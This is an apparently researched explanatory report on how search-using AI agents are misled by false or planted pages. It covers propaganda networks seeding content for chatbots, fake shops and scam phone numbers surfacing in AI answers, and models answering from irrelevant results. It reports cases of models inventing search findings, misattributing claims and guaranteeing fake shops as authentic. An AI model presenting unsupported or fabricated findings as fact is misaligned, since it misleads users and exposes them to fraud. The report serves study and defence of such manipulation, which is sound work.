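| | Second agent checks the report | 60–76% | 20–58% |
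| | Both | 60–76% | 15–62% |

The ranges for DeerFlow cover its three models.

The largest gains in *DRNoise* came from the two more specific prompts, which told GPT-5.4 to trust individual records over summaries. This helped it avoid the false page, which was always a summary in these tasks. A real user wouldn't know in advance what form the false page would take, and on the open web a summary is often right. The general prompt, which told the model to check its answer and not stop at the first plausible one, is therefore a fairer test. GPT-5.4 still got 72 of 100 tasks wrong with that prompt.

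Shah and Ozgur's prompt told the models to be sceptical and compare sources, but GPT-5 still fell to 18%. They didn't compare different prompts.

The instruction for DeerFlow was more detailed but still general. It told the agent to base its conclusions only on primary sources or on independent sources that didn't repeat one another, and to qualify or leave out any claim with weaker support. A ferry fare from a travel guide would fail this test until the agent found the ferry company's own page.

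For the later check, a second agent running the same model picked out the report's important claims, searched for evidence on each, and corrected or removed those that failed. This turns research back into the checking task that models are good at. But the second agent searched the same results, which still contained the false documents, so it could find them again and treat them as confirmation. With Intern-S1-Pro, 62% of reports adopted the false conclusion when the researchers used both remedies, compared with 57% and 58% when they used only one. That difference could be chance, and using both worked best for the other two models.

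Dong and colleagues found that a simple reminder about unreliable websites had little effect. Screening the search results with GPT-4.1-mini roughly halved the rate of bad answers, even though it missed more than half of the bad pages.

GPT-4.1-mini did better when it had to keep searching. When it could stop early, it gave the bad answer about 74% of the time, whether its limit was three, six or nine searches. When it had to use all of them, the rate fell to 50% with three searches, 44% with six and 37% with nine. This fits the stopping model, in which a larger budget helps only if the agent uses it.

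### How artificial are these tests?

A user's risk depends on both how often a search returns a false page and how often the agent adopts its answer. If one question in 200 brought up a page with a false answer, and the agent adopted that answer 55% of the time, about 0.3% of all answers would be wrong for this reason. The one-in-200 figure is invented, and none of these experiments measured the real rate.

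The closest evidence comes from Dong and colleagues, who ran 1,000 Google searches with queries that GPT-4.1 wrote to resemble those of real users. GPT-4.1 then judged the 8,933 pages returned and flagged 380 (4.3%) as probable content farms, which are sites that mass-produce shallow articles to attract search traffic, so at most 38% of the searches returned a flagged page. A content farm can still give the right answer, so pages with false answers are probably rarer.

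In another test, Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered 1,000 yes-or-no health questions with and without Google. Turning search on changed 46 answers. Most of the changes were toward accepting a risky treatment, often after the model read a source such as a personal blog. Larger models may be less easily swayed.

In their main test, the researchers added one bad page to the end of five real Google results. They used 300 questions and looked for several kinds of harm, including false claims, hidden advertising and biased answers. When the models could choose their own searches, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the bad answer 4.6% of the time, GPT-5 5.0% and GPT-4.1-mini 77.8%. False claims misled the models more often than any other kind of bad content.

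The best models may have done well partly because they could compare the bad page with good information in the real results. The test was also easier in some ways, because the researchers didn't ask for persuasive pages and kept only questions on which the bad page had already misled Qwen3-8B. Questions that a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, had failed produced higher failure rates. Dong and colleagues warn that their figures measure how susceptible agents are, not how often they fail in real use.

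The record-based tasks are artificial in a different way, because no true page states the answer, whereas on the web one often does. When *DRNoise* replaced one set of records with a page that stated the right answer, GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false page present rose from 12% to 63%. The lack of a direct answer therefore explains much of the drop in accuracy, but not all of it, since GPT-5.4 still gave the false answer on 29 of the 81 tasks it could solve without the false page.

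The false pages also matched the questions unusually well. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, tested a looser match by adding true documents that answered a slightly different question. For example, an agent asked which film officially won best picture might find a document about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake. Across 12 combinations of model and test, accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by 17.3 points at most.

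Part of that difference came from which pages the agents opened. In a sample of 100 questions, the added documents appeared in both agents' search results every time. Tongyi Deep Research opened at least one of them in 74 runs, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in two. On the same set of questions, Tongyi gave the answer to the wrong question 27% of the time, compared with 8% for Gemini. Telling another model, GPT-5 mini, to check exactly what each piece of evidence supported cut its rate of this error from 20.7% to 14.3%.

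A false page that poorly matches the question therefore does much less damage than one written for it. Ordinary errors on the web will often be poor matches, but publishers who use GEO write pages for particular questions, so the harsher tests are more relevant to their pages.

Invented subjects also make false claims harder for a model to detect, because it has no background information about Orison Fabrication or the magazine that praised it. On a real subject, it might recognise an implausible claim or a site with a poor reputation. The long-report experiment used real subjects and live searches, and the agents still adopted most of the false conclusions. But some of those conclusions concerned things that don't exist, such as the chemistry feature, so few real pages would have contradicted them.

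Finally, the models are getting old. The newest model tested in the invented-world experiment was GPT-5, and the newest in the record-based one were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Newer models may do better, but GPT-5.4's drop from 82% to 16% shows that a later model isn't automatically safer when the task is hard.

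## Are propaganda networks and scammers reaching users this way?

Propagandists and scammers get material into AI answers, at least for some of the questions researchers ask. In audits of one Russian network, chatbots repeated false claims in between 5% and a third of answers, depending partly on the questions. In a shopping test, about 9% of answers included a risky website. None of these tests measured how many ordinary users saw such an answer, believed it or lost money because of it.

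### A news network with few readers

Pravda (Russian for "truth") is a network of about 150 websites that look like news outlets. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, it copies its stories from others, including Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, rather than writing its own. It covers 49 countries in dozens of languages and has spread at least 207 provably false claims. In February 2025, for example, it claimed that Ukraine had secretly paid Angelina Jolie and other Hollywood stars, according to *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* by DFRLab, a research group that investigates disinformation.

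Estimates of the network's output vary. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, put it at about 3.6 million articles a year, or roughly 10,000 a day. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted about 6,000 a day in 2024, according to Pulse-Z. By May 2025, the institute counted up to 23,000 a day.

*A new type of disinformation campaign based on LLM grooming* describes sites with awkward, machine-translated text and few if any visitors. The American Sunlight Project therefore suspected that the intended readers were language models. It used the term "LLM grooming" for a network publishing so much material that models pick it up and repeat it. Its report, *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), says only that the network "appears" to be set up for this purpose. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from how the sites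 look and how much they publish.

*Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?* reports that some researchers think the network exists mainly to show Western observers how influential Russia is. Exaggerating the reach of such campaigns also helps the people who run them justify their budgets.

The most direct evidence of intent is a remark by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow. He told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives, "we can actually change worldwide AI". This shows that Russian officials had heard the idea, but it doesn't show that Pravda's operators were acting on it.

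### Training data or live search?

A Pravda article could reach a chatbot's users through the model's training data or through live search. A claim learned in training comes without a link, and a company can remove a site from its search results much more easily than it can remove a claim from a trained model.

News reports often confuse retrieved data with training data. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) wrote in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that Pravda was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", but Meduza reported the same findings under the headline *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

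There is little direct evidence on whether propaganda reaches language models through their training data. DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found 1,907 links to the Pravda network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages, with almost half in the Russian edition and 133 in the English one. Language models learn from Wikipedia, so the researchers worry that the network's claims could enter training data through it. However, a footnote link gives a model only the article's address, not its text. The Wikipedia sentence that the link supports may also be true, since many of the links were on biographies and timelines of the war.

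State media may have more influence on models in languages where it dominates. NPR describes a study in Nature in which models' answers about China's government were more positive in Chinese than in English. The researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. But those governments tightly control what people publish in their languages, while Pravda's English pages compete with the rest of the English-language web.

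### Why did two audits get such different results?

The best-known figure comes from a March 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites and so benefits from concern about unreliable ones. Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, on 15 false claims that Pravda had spread. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the claim in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no conclusive answer in 18.2%. Some answers that debunked a claim still cited a Pravda page.

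NewsGuard claims more in its summary than these results show. It describes 3.6 million propaganda articles as "now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", but 3.6 million is the number of articles the network published in a year, and the audit tested only 15 claims.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, reports a much lower figure. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 and told them to list their sources. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site.

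| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers linking to Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims that major media had debunked (3 questions) | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit (5) | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| Detailed claims from Pravda stories (5) | Were NATO generals killed in Sumy by a Russian Iskander missile? | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

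The choice of questions and chatbots can greatly change the result. Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 links, all in response to the ten narrower questions, so it cited Pravda in 35% of its 80 answers to those questions. Someone who tested only Copilot on narrow questions could report that a third of its answers cited Russian propaganda, while someone who asked all four chatbots about well-known claims would report that none did.

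But the choice of claims can't explain the whole gap between the audits, because five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard. Even if all 21 false answers had been to those five questions, the rate for those questions would be 21 out of 160, or 13%, which is still far below 33.5%.

NewsGuard also tested six more chatbots than Alyukov and colleagues did. They say it worded its prompts to get past the chatbots' safety filters, while they asked plain questions. AI companies also had almost seven weeks between the two studies to correct the answers NewsGuard had criticised.

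NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its scoring rules, so it is hard to say how much each difference matters. Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of lumping together answers that repeated a claim and answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard did report debunked claims as a separate category, but outsiders can't check how accurately it sorted the answers.

A link to Pravda doesn't always mean a chatbot accepted its claims. In the Harvard study, only four of the 34 answers with links used them to support a false claim. Of the other 30, about two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation campaigns. The rest treated Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which makes it look more credible than it is.

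### Is it grooming or a data void?

Alyukov and colleagues think data voids explain the links better than grooming does. Pravda pages appeared only in answers to questions so specific that few reliable pages covered them. If flooding the web had worked, the researchers argue, Pravda pages would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. They also doubt that Pravda deliberately targets gaps in coverage, because it copies pro-Kremlin stories whether or not Western media have covered them.

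This is a good explanation of why Copilot cited Pravda, but it doesn't explain most of the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never linked to Pravda. It might have found the claims on other websites, learned them in training or simply guessed. The researchers think guessing is unlikely to be the main cause, because several chatbots gave false answers to the same questions. A claim learned in training wouldn't come with a link, so counting links can't rule out grooming through training data.

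The grooming and data void explanations can also both be true, because a data void explains why a chatbot cites a page, and grooming is a theory about why someone published it. A network that publishes thousands of stories a day will fill some voids whether or not anyone planned to.

The disagreement is partly about what "grooming" means. Alyukov and colleagues describe it as a form of data poisoning, an attack on the material used to train a model. Sadeghi (2026), in *How disinformation reaches AI chatbots*, defines it as publishing low-credibility material at scale so that it becomes part of what AI systems "retrieve and synthesize". By that definition, a Pravda link that appears because of a data void could count as successful grooming. Sadeghi now works for Alethea, which sells a service for detecting disinformation campaigns.

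Pravda pages sometimes turn up in answers even when the user hasn't asked a narrow question about a Russian claim. In March 2025, an analyst asked ChatGPT about a statistic on transgender people, and the answer cited a Pravda site. DFRLab reports the case but has no figures on how often this happens.

### Did chatbots do better in 2026?

In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran that had first appeared since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots pointed out that Ukraine hadn't bombed the monastery.

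The chatbots debunked the false stories in about three-quarters of their answers. NPR counted the rest against them, though some were only muddled. For example, one false story was that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed it to the French magazine Le Point, which had never reported it, and didn't add until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. A reader who stopped before then would have come away believing the story.

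Three-quarters is better than the 48.2% in NewsGuard's 2025 audit, but the two tests used different claims, chatbots and scoring rules, so comparing them doesn't show how much chatbots have improved.

NPR's comparison with ordinary search is more useful because it used the same questions. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the false story uncritically. An AI answer failed if it didn't challenge the story at all. By these criteria, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, but Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of those they covered. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its result rests on fewer than 15 answers.

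Google objected that users rarely ask such questions and that many of the "failed" answers gave helpful context and links. The first objection is fair, since the researchers wrote every question around a known falsehood. NPR's results show how the products handle propaganda when a user asks about it, but not how often users ask.

The NPR report also offers some support for the data-void explanation. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich has found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when a topic has many questionable sources and few reliable ones. In NPR's test, Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a story than in those that succeeded. The sources may have misled Claude, or the hardest stories may have had few other sources.

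Israel, like Russia, has been accused of trying to influence chatbots. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a website for a fake US think tank that published about a hundred unsigned "reports" in nine days. The Guardian had reported that the site was part of an Israeli-funded effort to get chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. According to a researcher at the Quincy Institute, a US think tank, the Israeli government paid the advertising firm that built the site nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. This suggests that someone thought the tactic was worth paying for, but it doesn't show that the site changed any chatbot's answers.

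### Fake shops

Scammers need far fewer successes than propagandists do, since one buyer who enters a card number on a fake site can be worth the effort. In September 2026, Podqi, which sells anti-counterfeiting services to brands, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands, including Birkenstock and Le Creuset, and collected 6,795 answers in two rounds. According to Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or about 9% overall.

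Podqi counted an answer even if it mentioned a risky site only to warn the user about it. Most did no such thing:

| What the answer did with the risky site | Share of answers with a risky site | Approximate share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended it as a place to shop | 57% | 5% |
| Included it without a warning | 34% | 3% |
| Warned the user | 9% | 1% |

ChatGPT warned users in 24% of its answers that included risky sites. If each service gave about a third of all the answers, the other two together warned users about 3% of the time. In one answer, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that the site's products were authentic.

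Podqi's definition of a risky site included abandoned web addresses, as well as shops that impersonate a brand and sellers of suspected counterfeits. An abandoned address can't take anyone's money unless a scammer acquires it later, so the 9% is probably higher than the share of answers that included a working scam shop at the time. Podqi sells brand protection, which gives it an interest in a broad definition.

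As in the propaganda audits, the result depends on the questions asked. Questions about international delivery and regional websites produced risky sites 16% of the time, and the chatbots sometimes made up regional shops for brands that had none. Well-known brands had about half as many problems as smaller ones. The overall rate also fell within a single month, from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second.

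The test also doesn't show how many people lost money, because Podqi had no data on how often people clicked the links or bought something. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot where to buy something, and it recommends a risky site to 5% of them (500 people). If we invent rates and say that one in ten of those people clicks the link and one in five of those who click buys something, ten people pay a risky shop. Google and OpenAI said they were still improving their protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its strong results in independent tests but acknowledged that no service is perfectly accurate.

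In June 2026, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT's shopping results linked to fake versions of two British retailers' websites, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm, according to TechSpot's *PSA* (2026). The fake shops took orders, delivered nothing and stole customers' payment details. Ask Silver has an interest in publicising such scams, and it did not report how many customers came from ChatGPT.

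The Russell & Bromley case looks like a data void. The company went into administration (a British form of insolvency) in January 2026, and Next absorbed it. Its official website disappeared while people kept searching for its shoes and bags, so fake shops had little competition. A data void can't explain the Dunelm case, because Dunelm still has its own website.

Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that scammers may have "poisoned" the language model behind ChatGPT. Live search is a simpler explanation, at least in the Russell & Bromley case, because it can find a fake shop a week after it opens.

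### Fake customer service

Scammers have also placed fake customer-service numbers where AI products can find them. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (September 2026) reported that three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, had built a system that detected active campaigns against 374 brands. These were mainly airlines, travel platforms and banks, including Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. People who asked about a cancelled flight or a branch's opening hours could get a scammer's phone number instead of the company's.

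The 374 brands are those that scammers targeted, not those for which a chatbot gave out a fake phone number. The researchers documented some fake numbers in AI answers, but the Globes report gives no rate comparable to Podqi's. The report also relies on the researchers' own detection system, and they stand to gain recognition, and possibly customers, if companies take the problem seriously.

The companies disagreed about who was responsible. Most of the affected brands that responded told the researchers they weren't, because nobody had broken into their systems. Google replied that the programme it uses to pay people for reporting security flaws doesn't cover misleading AI answers. OpenAI closed the report because it couldn't reproduce the findings, noting that a model's answers vary from one query to the next.

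OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it doesn't mean the original answers were harmless. In Podqi's test, 85% of Perplexity's answers contained no risky site, so a single attempt to reproduce a bad answer could easily fail. Even if only some answers are bad, many people can receive one if enough people ask.

A fake phone number can also be harder to spot than a fake shop. A shopper has to open the fake shop's website, where a strange address or an 80% discount might give it away. But a user can call a phone number straight from the AI answer without seeing the page it came from.

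The people who answer these calls often do what the caller wants, but charge far more than the company would. Suppose someone calls a fake number for the Stane Island ferry and pays £40 for a £15 return ticket. If the ticket works, the passenger may never realise they were overcharged. Even a careful count of complaints would therefore miss some victims.

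## What do models do when a search finds nothing useful?

Models often answer anyway. In one experiment, researchers deleted the pages that held the answers to 257 questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 admitted only once that it didn't know. It gave 107 right answers from memory and 136 that the researchers scored as wrong. Some smaller models almost stopped guessing when the search tool reported finding nothing, but Opus kept answering.

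### Why a miss looks like a hit

A search tool returns its nearest matches even when none of them contains the answer, so a failed search can give the model a plausible number to copy. For example, a search for the Stane Island fare might bring up a page listing a £9 return ticket to another island.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a simulated search engine in *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World*. They wrote 1,608 questions about invented future events, such as football transfers, so that models couldn't answer from memory. A language model acted as the search engine and returned four news snippets for every query. If the query asked for one of the facts needed for the answer, at least one snippet contained it. Otherwise, all four were on a related topic but useless.

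GPT-5 ran an average of 8.6 searches per question, and only about 12% of its searches found a needed fact. It had found an average of 19% of the needed facts when it answered. It still answered 33% of the questions correctly, though some questions ask which of two clubs or companies did better, so a guess could be correct. The simulated engine was also stricter than a real one, because it returned only noise when a query covered several facts at once.

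Early evidence points to the same problem in real products. In February 2025, the Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify each article and its publisher, date and web address. According to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the tools answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly, although an ordinary Google search found every article in its first three results. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Copilot was the exception and declined more often than it answered.

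The products have changed a lot since then, and few people use a chatbot to trace an excerpt. The Tow Center also couldn't see what each tool's search had returned, so a wrong answer could mean either that the search had failed or that the model had ignored the right result.

### Deleting the answer from the index

Chandradevan and colleagues removed that uncertainty by controlling the index, which held 21 million Wikipedia passages. They used 257 questions from Natural Questions, which collects questions that people typed into Google, and 300 from HotpotQA, whose questions take two steps to answer. Each agent answered every question with the full index and again after the researchers had deleted the relevant Wikipedia articles and blocked any other passage that contained the answer. The researchers checked all 266,969 passages that the agents saw after the removal and found no answers, so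 a right answer had to come from the model's memory.

The agents could search up to eight times and usually saw five passages per search. Their instructions told them to use the search tool and to write "unknown" if they couldn't answer. With the ordinary tool and the answers deleted, Opus 5.5 did as follows on the 257 Natural Questions items:

| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said "unknown" | 1 | 0.4% |
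| Wrong or hedged answer | 136 | 52.9% |
| Right answer from memory | 107 | 41.6% |
| No final answer | 13 | 5.1% |

The 136 is an upper limit because the scoring software marked an answer as right only if it contained one of the stored answers, so it could mark a right answer in different words as wrong. The researchers had a language model audit the scoring. The audit confirmed that the software was too strict in this way, but found that it identified abstentions reliably.

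Opus also missed many questions when the pages were available. With the full index, the same software counted 139 right answers. Deleting the pages lowered that total by 32, so missing pages can't explain most of the 136 wrong answers.

Across the agents, 65% of the wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage in the search results. A user who saw a link to that passage might think it supported the answer.

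### What if the tool reports a miss?

The researchers then changed the search tool to return a short message instead of passages when the answer was missing from the index. The table shows the Natural Questions results for a message saying that the search had found nothing reliable and that the index might not contain the information.

| Model | "Unknown", ordinary tool | "Unknown", with the message | Wrong or hedged, ordinary tool | Wrong or hedged, with the message |
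|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4% | 99.6% | 69.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2% | 90.7% | 79.0% | 7.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% | 34.2% | 50.6% | 37.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.7% | 7.4% | 38.5% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4% | 2.7% | 52.9% | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 35.0% | 35.4% |
| Search-R1 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 94.2% | 92.6% |

The two Qwen models nearly always accepted the message and abstained. Haiku did so about a third of the time here, but 80% of the time on the HotpotQA questions.

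Opus and Sonnet 5.5 mostly ignored the message and answered from memory. The message may still have helped Opus a little, since Opus's wrong answers fell from 136 to 119 and its right answers rose from 107 to 119. This is possibly because Opus no longer had irrelevant passages to copy from. The improvement on HotpotQA was smaller and could be chance.

Search-R1 behaved worst. After a refusal, it searched more and then answered anyway. In 72% of the cases where that answer was wrong, its written reasoning reported a finding that no search had returned. In one run, the tool returned only four refusals, and the model wrote, "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius." That is true in *Hamlet*, but it didn't come from the searches. Search-R1 is a small research model whose training never rewarded it for saying "unknown", so this result doesn't show that commercial products invent findings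 as often.

The abstention rate varied with the wording of the message. The researchers tried five versions, and the table shows the average rate for Haiku and the two Qwen models across both sets of questions.

| What the tool returned | Models abstained |
|---|---|
| The usual passages | 24.4% |
| The usual passages, with a warning that they might be irrelevant | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
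| A bare code meaning "no result" | 79.5% |
| The code and an explanation | 83.7% |
| The code, the explanation and advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

The warning had little effect, probably because the models could still see the passages. The advice mattered most for Haiku. On Natural Questions, Haiku abstained 25% of the time when it got an empty list, which is what Anthropic's search tool returns when nothing matches. With the full advice, it abstained 70% of the time.

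### Can a search tool tell that it has failed?

In those tests the researchers told the tool which answers they had deleted. It never refused a question that the index could answer, so the refusals couldn't reduce accuracy on those questions. A real search tool would have to detect a failed search without that information.

The researchers tested several ways to do this. The simplest used ranking scores to estimate whether a search had succeeded. With Qwen3-8B on Natural Questions, it refused at least once on only 16% of the unanswerable questions. The most sensitive used a language model to judge each passage and refused when none passed. It refused at least once on 61% of the unanswerable questions, but also on 28% of the answerable ones.

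Those false refusals could outnumber the correct ones if most searches succeed. Suppose the index has no answer for 50 of 1,000 questions. At these rates, the tool would refuse about 31 of the 50 and about 270 of the other 950, so about nine in ten refusals would be for questions the index could answer. The 5% failure rate is invented. In a small or patchy index, more searches would fail, and a larger share of refusals would be correct.

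A false refusal doesn't always turn a right answer into a wrong one, because the agent can search again or might have been wrong anyway. When the tool used the language-model judge, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the answerable Natural Questions items fell only from 31.5% to 30.4%. Haiku's accuracy on HotpotQA fell more, from 54% to 45%. Opus's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 54% to 58%, perhaps because the judge also removed irrelevant passages from successful searches.

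### When searching is worse than not searching

Useless results can also keep a model from giving an answer it would otherwise have given. *LiveBrowseComp* tested six models on difficult, puzzle-like questions, first without search. The researchers then gave the models a search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer, leaving only documents that were irrelevant or merely looked useful. A model scored a point for a question if at least one of its four attempts was right.

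| Model | Without search | With useless search |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

*LiveBrowseComp* argues that agents search mainly to confirm their own guesses. An agent that suspects the right answer looks for support, finds none, and may then follow a misleading document to a different answer. The search records fit this explanation. Most queries came from the agents' own ideas, and when the agents retrieved a document that supported the right answer, they used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

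But some of the drop may come from agents rightly admitting that they found no evidence. The instructions told models without search to make their best guess when uncertain, while the usual instructions for models with search told them to research carefully and note uncertainty. An agent that reported finding no evidence would have scored zero, the same as one that gave a wrong answer. The published scores don't separate these two cases, so they don't show how many right guesses the agents replaced with wrong answers.

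Opus seems to have behaved differently in the deleted-page test, where it kept giving right answers from memory despite useless search results. This may be because many Natural Questions items ask for a single well-known fact, while the puzzles give a string of clues, so a model's first guess is less reliable on the puzzles.

To test how well agents search when they can't rely on memory, the same researchers wrote 335 new puzzles that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without search, all the models scored below 2%. With search, eleven models scored between 28% and 43%, 14 to 36 points lower than their scores on the older puzzles. People solved about 30% of each set, so the new puzzles weren't noticeably harder for them. A good score on older questions therefore may not show how much an agent depends on what it already knows.

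### Results that conflict or don't help

Real search results often mix useful and useless pages. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 254 questions for which Google gives either conflicting answers or no correct answer. The answers existed online, but finding them took better queries or careful reading. Each question took more than an hour to write and check.

The researchers put Google results directly into the prompt of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Its accuracy fell from 22.4% without the results to 11.0% with them. The type of result made little difference to the size of the drop:

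| Search results | DeepSeek-R1 without them | DeepSeek-R1 with them |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | 23.6% | 12.5% |
| Unhelpful | 20.9% | 9.1% |

The age of the answer mattered much more. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 35.6% to 14.8% when the answer dated from before 2024, but rose from 0% to 5.4% when it dated from 2025. The search results apparently interfered with facts the model had learned in training but helped a little with facts it couldn't have learned. DeepSeek-R1 also declined to answer more often than some other models, which may account for part of its drop.

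Models that ran their own searches did better. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 37.8% without search to 63.8% with it. On the 111 hardest questions, which earlier models had failed on every attempt, it rose from 15.3% to 43.2%. The researchers tested GPT-5 after publishing the questions, so it may have seen some of the answers in training or found them online.

Pham and colleagues also report that more reasoning didn't reliably help. On the hardest questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 11.7% at low effort, 17.1% at medium and 14.4% at high. Those scores represent 13, 19 and 16 right answers out of 111, so the differences could be chance. The questions were hard for people too. Five researchers who could use Google freely averaged 39% on a sample of 50 questions, and the best scored 64%.

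### Questions that have no answer

Sometimes a search finds nothing because there is nothing to find. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable ones included:

- questions about the unknown, such as who won the 2030 World Cup
- questions with a false assumption, such as how many eggs tigers lay
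- questions that leave out something important, such as what the capital of Georgia is (which could mean the country or the US state)

The researchers counted a response as an abstention if it withheld a direct answer, asked for clarification or gave an essential caveat. They ran each model with and without search, which usually covered a recent copy of Wikipedia.

| Average of nine models | Without search | With search |
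|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions: right answer | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Unanswerable questions: abstained | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| – Unknown answer | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| – False assumption | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| – Missing information | 27.7% | 22.0% |

Search broadly helped models with answerable questions, but it also made them abstain less often on unanswerable ones. Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The rates of the other eight models fell by only about 2.5 points on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, abstained slightly more often with search.

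The low rates for missing information also depend partly on what counts as missing. An American who asks for the capital of Georgia probably wants Atlanta, so a direct answer isn't necessarily a mistake.

The researchers say the problem is worst in reasoning models and deep research systems. Their evidence is strong for computing cost but weaker for abstention. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high almost tripled the computing cost per correct response, and the cost for OpenAI's deep research version of o4-mini was more than 221 times that of GPT-4o mini without search. But the same increase in effort reduced o4-mini's abstention rate only from 46.6% to 45.4%, and the largest drop in the study was in Hermes3-3B, which isn't a reasoning model.

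### Pages that say nobody knows

The search results were a much better guide to whether a model would abstain. Xie and colleagues had a language model sort the retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated the question had none. On unanswerable questions, models abstained only 16% to 20% of the time when all the sorted documents seemed to support an answer, compared with 89% to 99% of the time when all of them indicated there was none.

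This is only an association. When a question is well known to have no answer, a search finds pages that say so, but a model might also recognise the question without them. Pages saying that a question has no answer were also uncommon, making up 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions. People rarely write such pages. For example, no page says that Stane Island has no night ferry.

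The researchers tried to fill this gap by writing ten documents for each question that said it had no answer, and adding them to the collection. Abstention on the unanswerable questions rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the new documents ranked too low for the models to see them. Changing the instructions worked better. The table gives averages for six models:

| Remedy | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
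|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Added documents | 70.9% | 53.8% |
| Telling the model that it may abstain | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| Having the model first judge whether the question has an answer | 69.9% | 61.5% |
| Showing examples of good abstentions | 69.6% | 63.4% |

The three changes to the instructions raised abstention by 10 to 13 points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than two points. Models still tried to answer more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

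Earlier questions in a conversation can also affect whether a model abstains. GPT-4o mini became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones, while its abstention rate stayed about the same or rose slightly after a series of unanswerable ones.

### Is a right answer from memory a failure?

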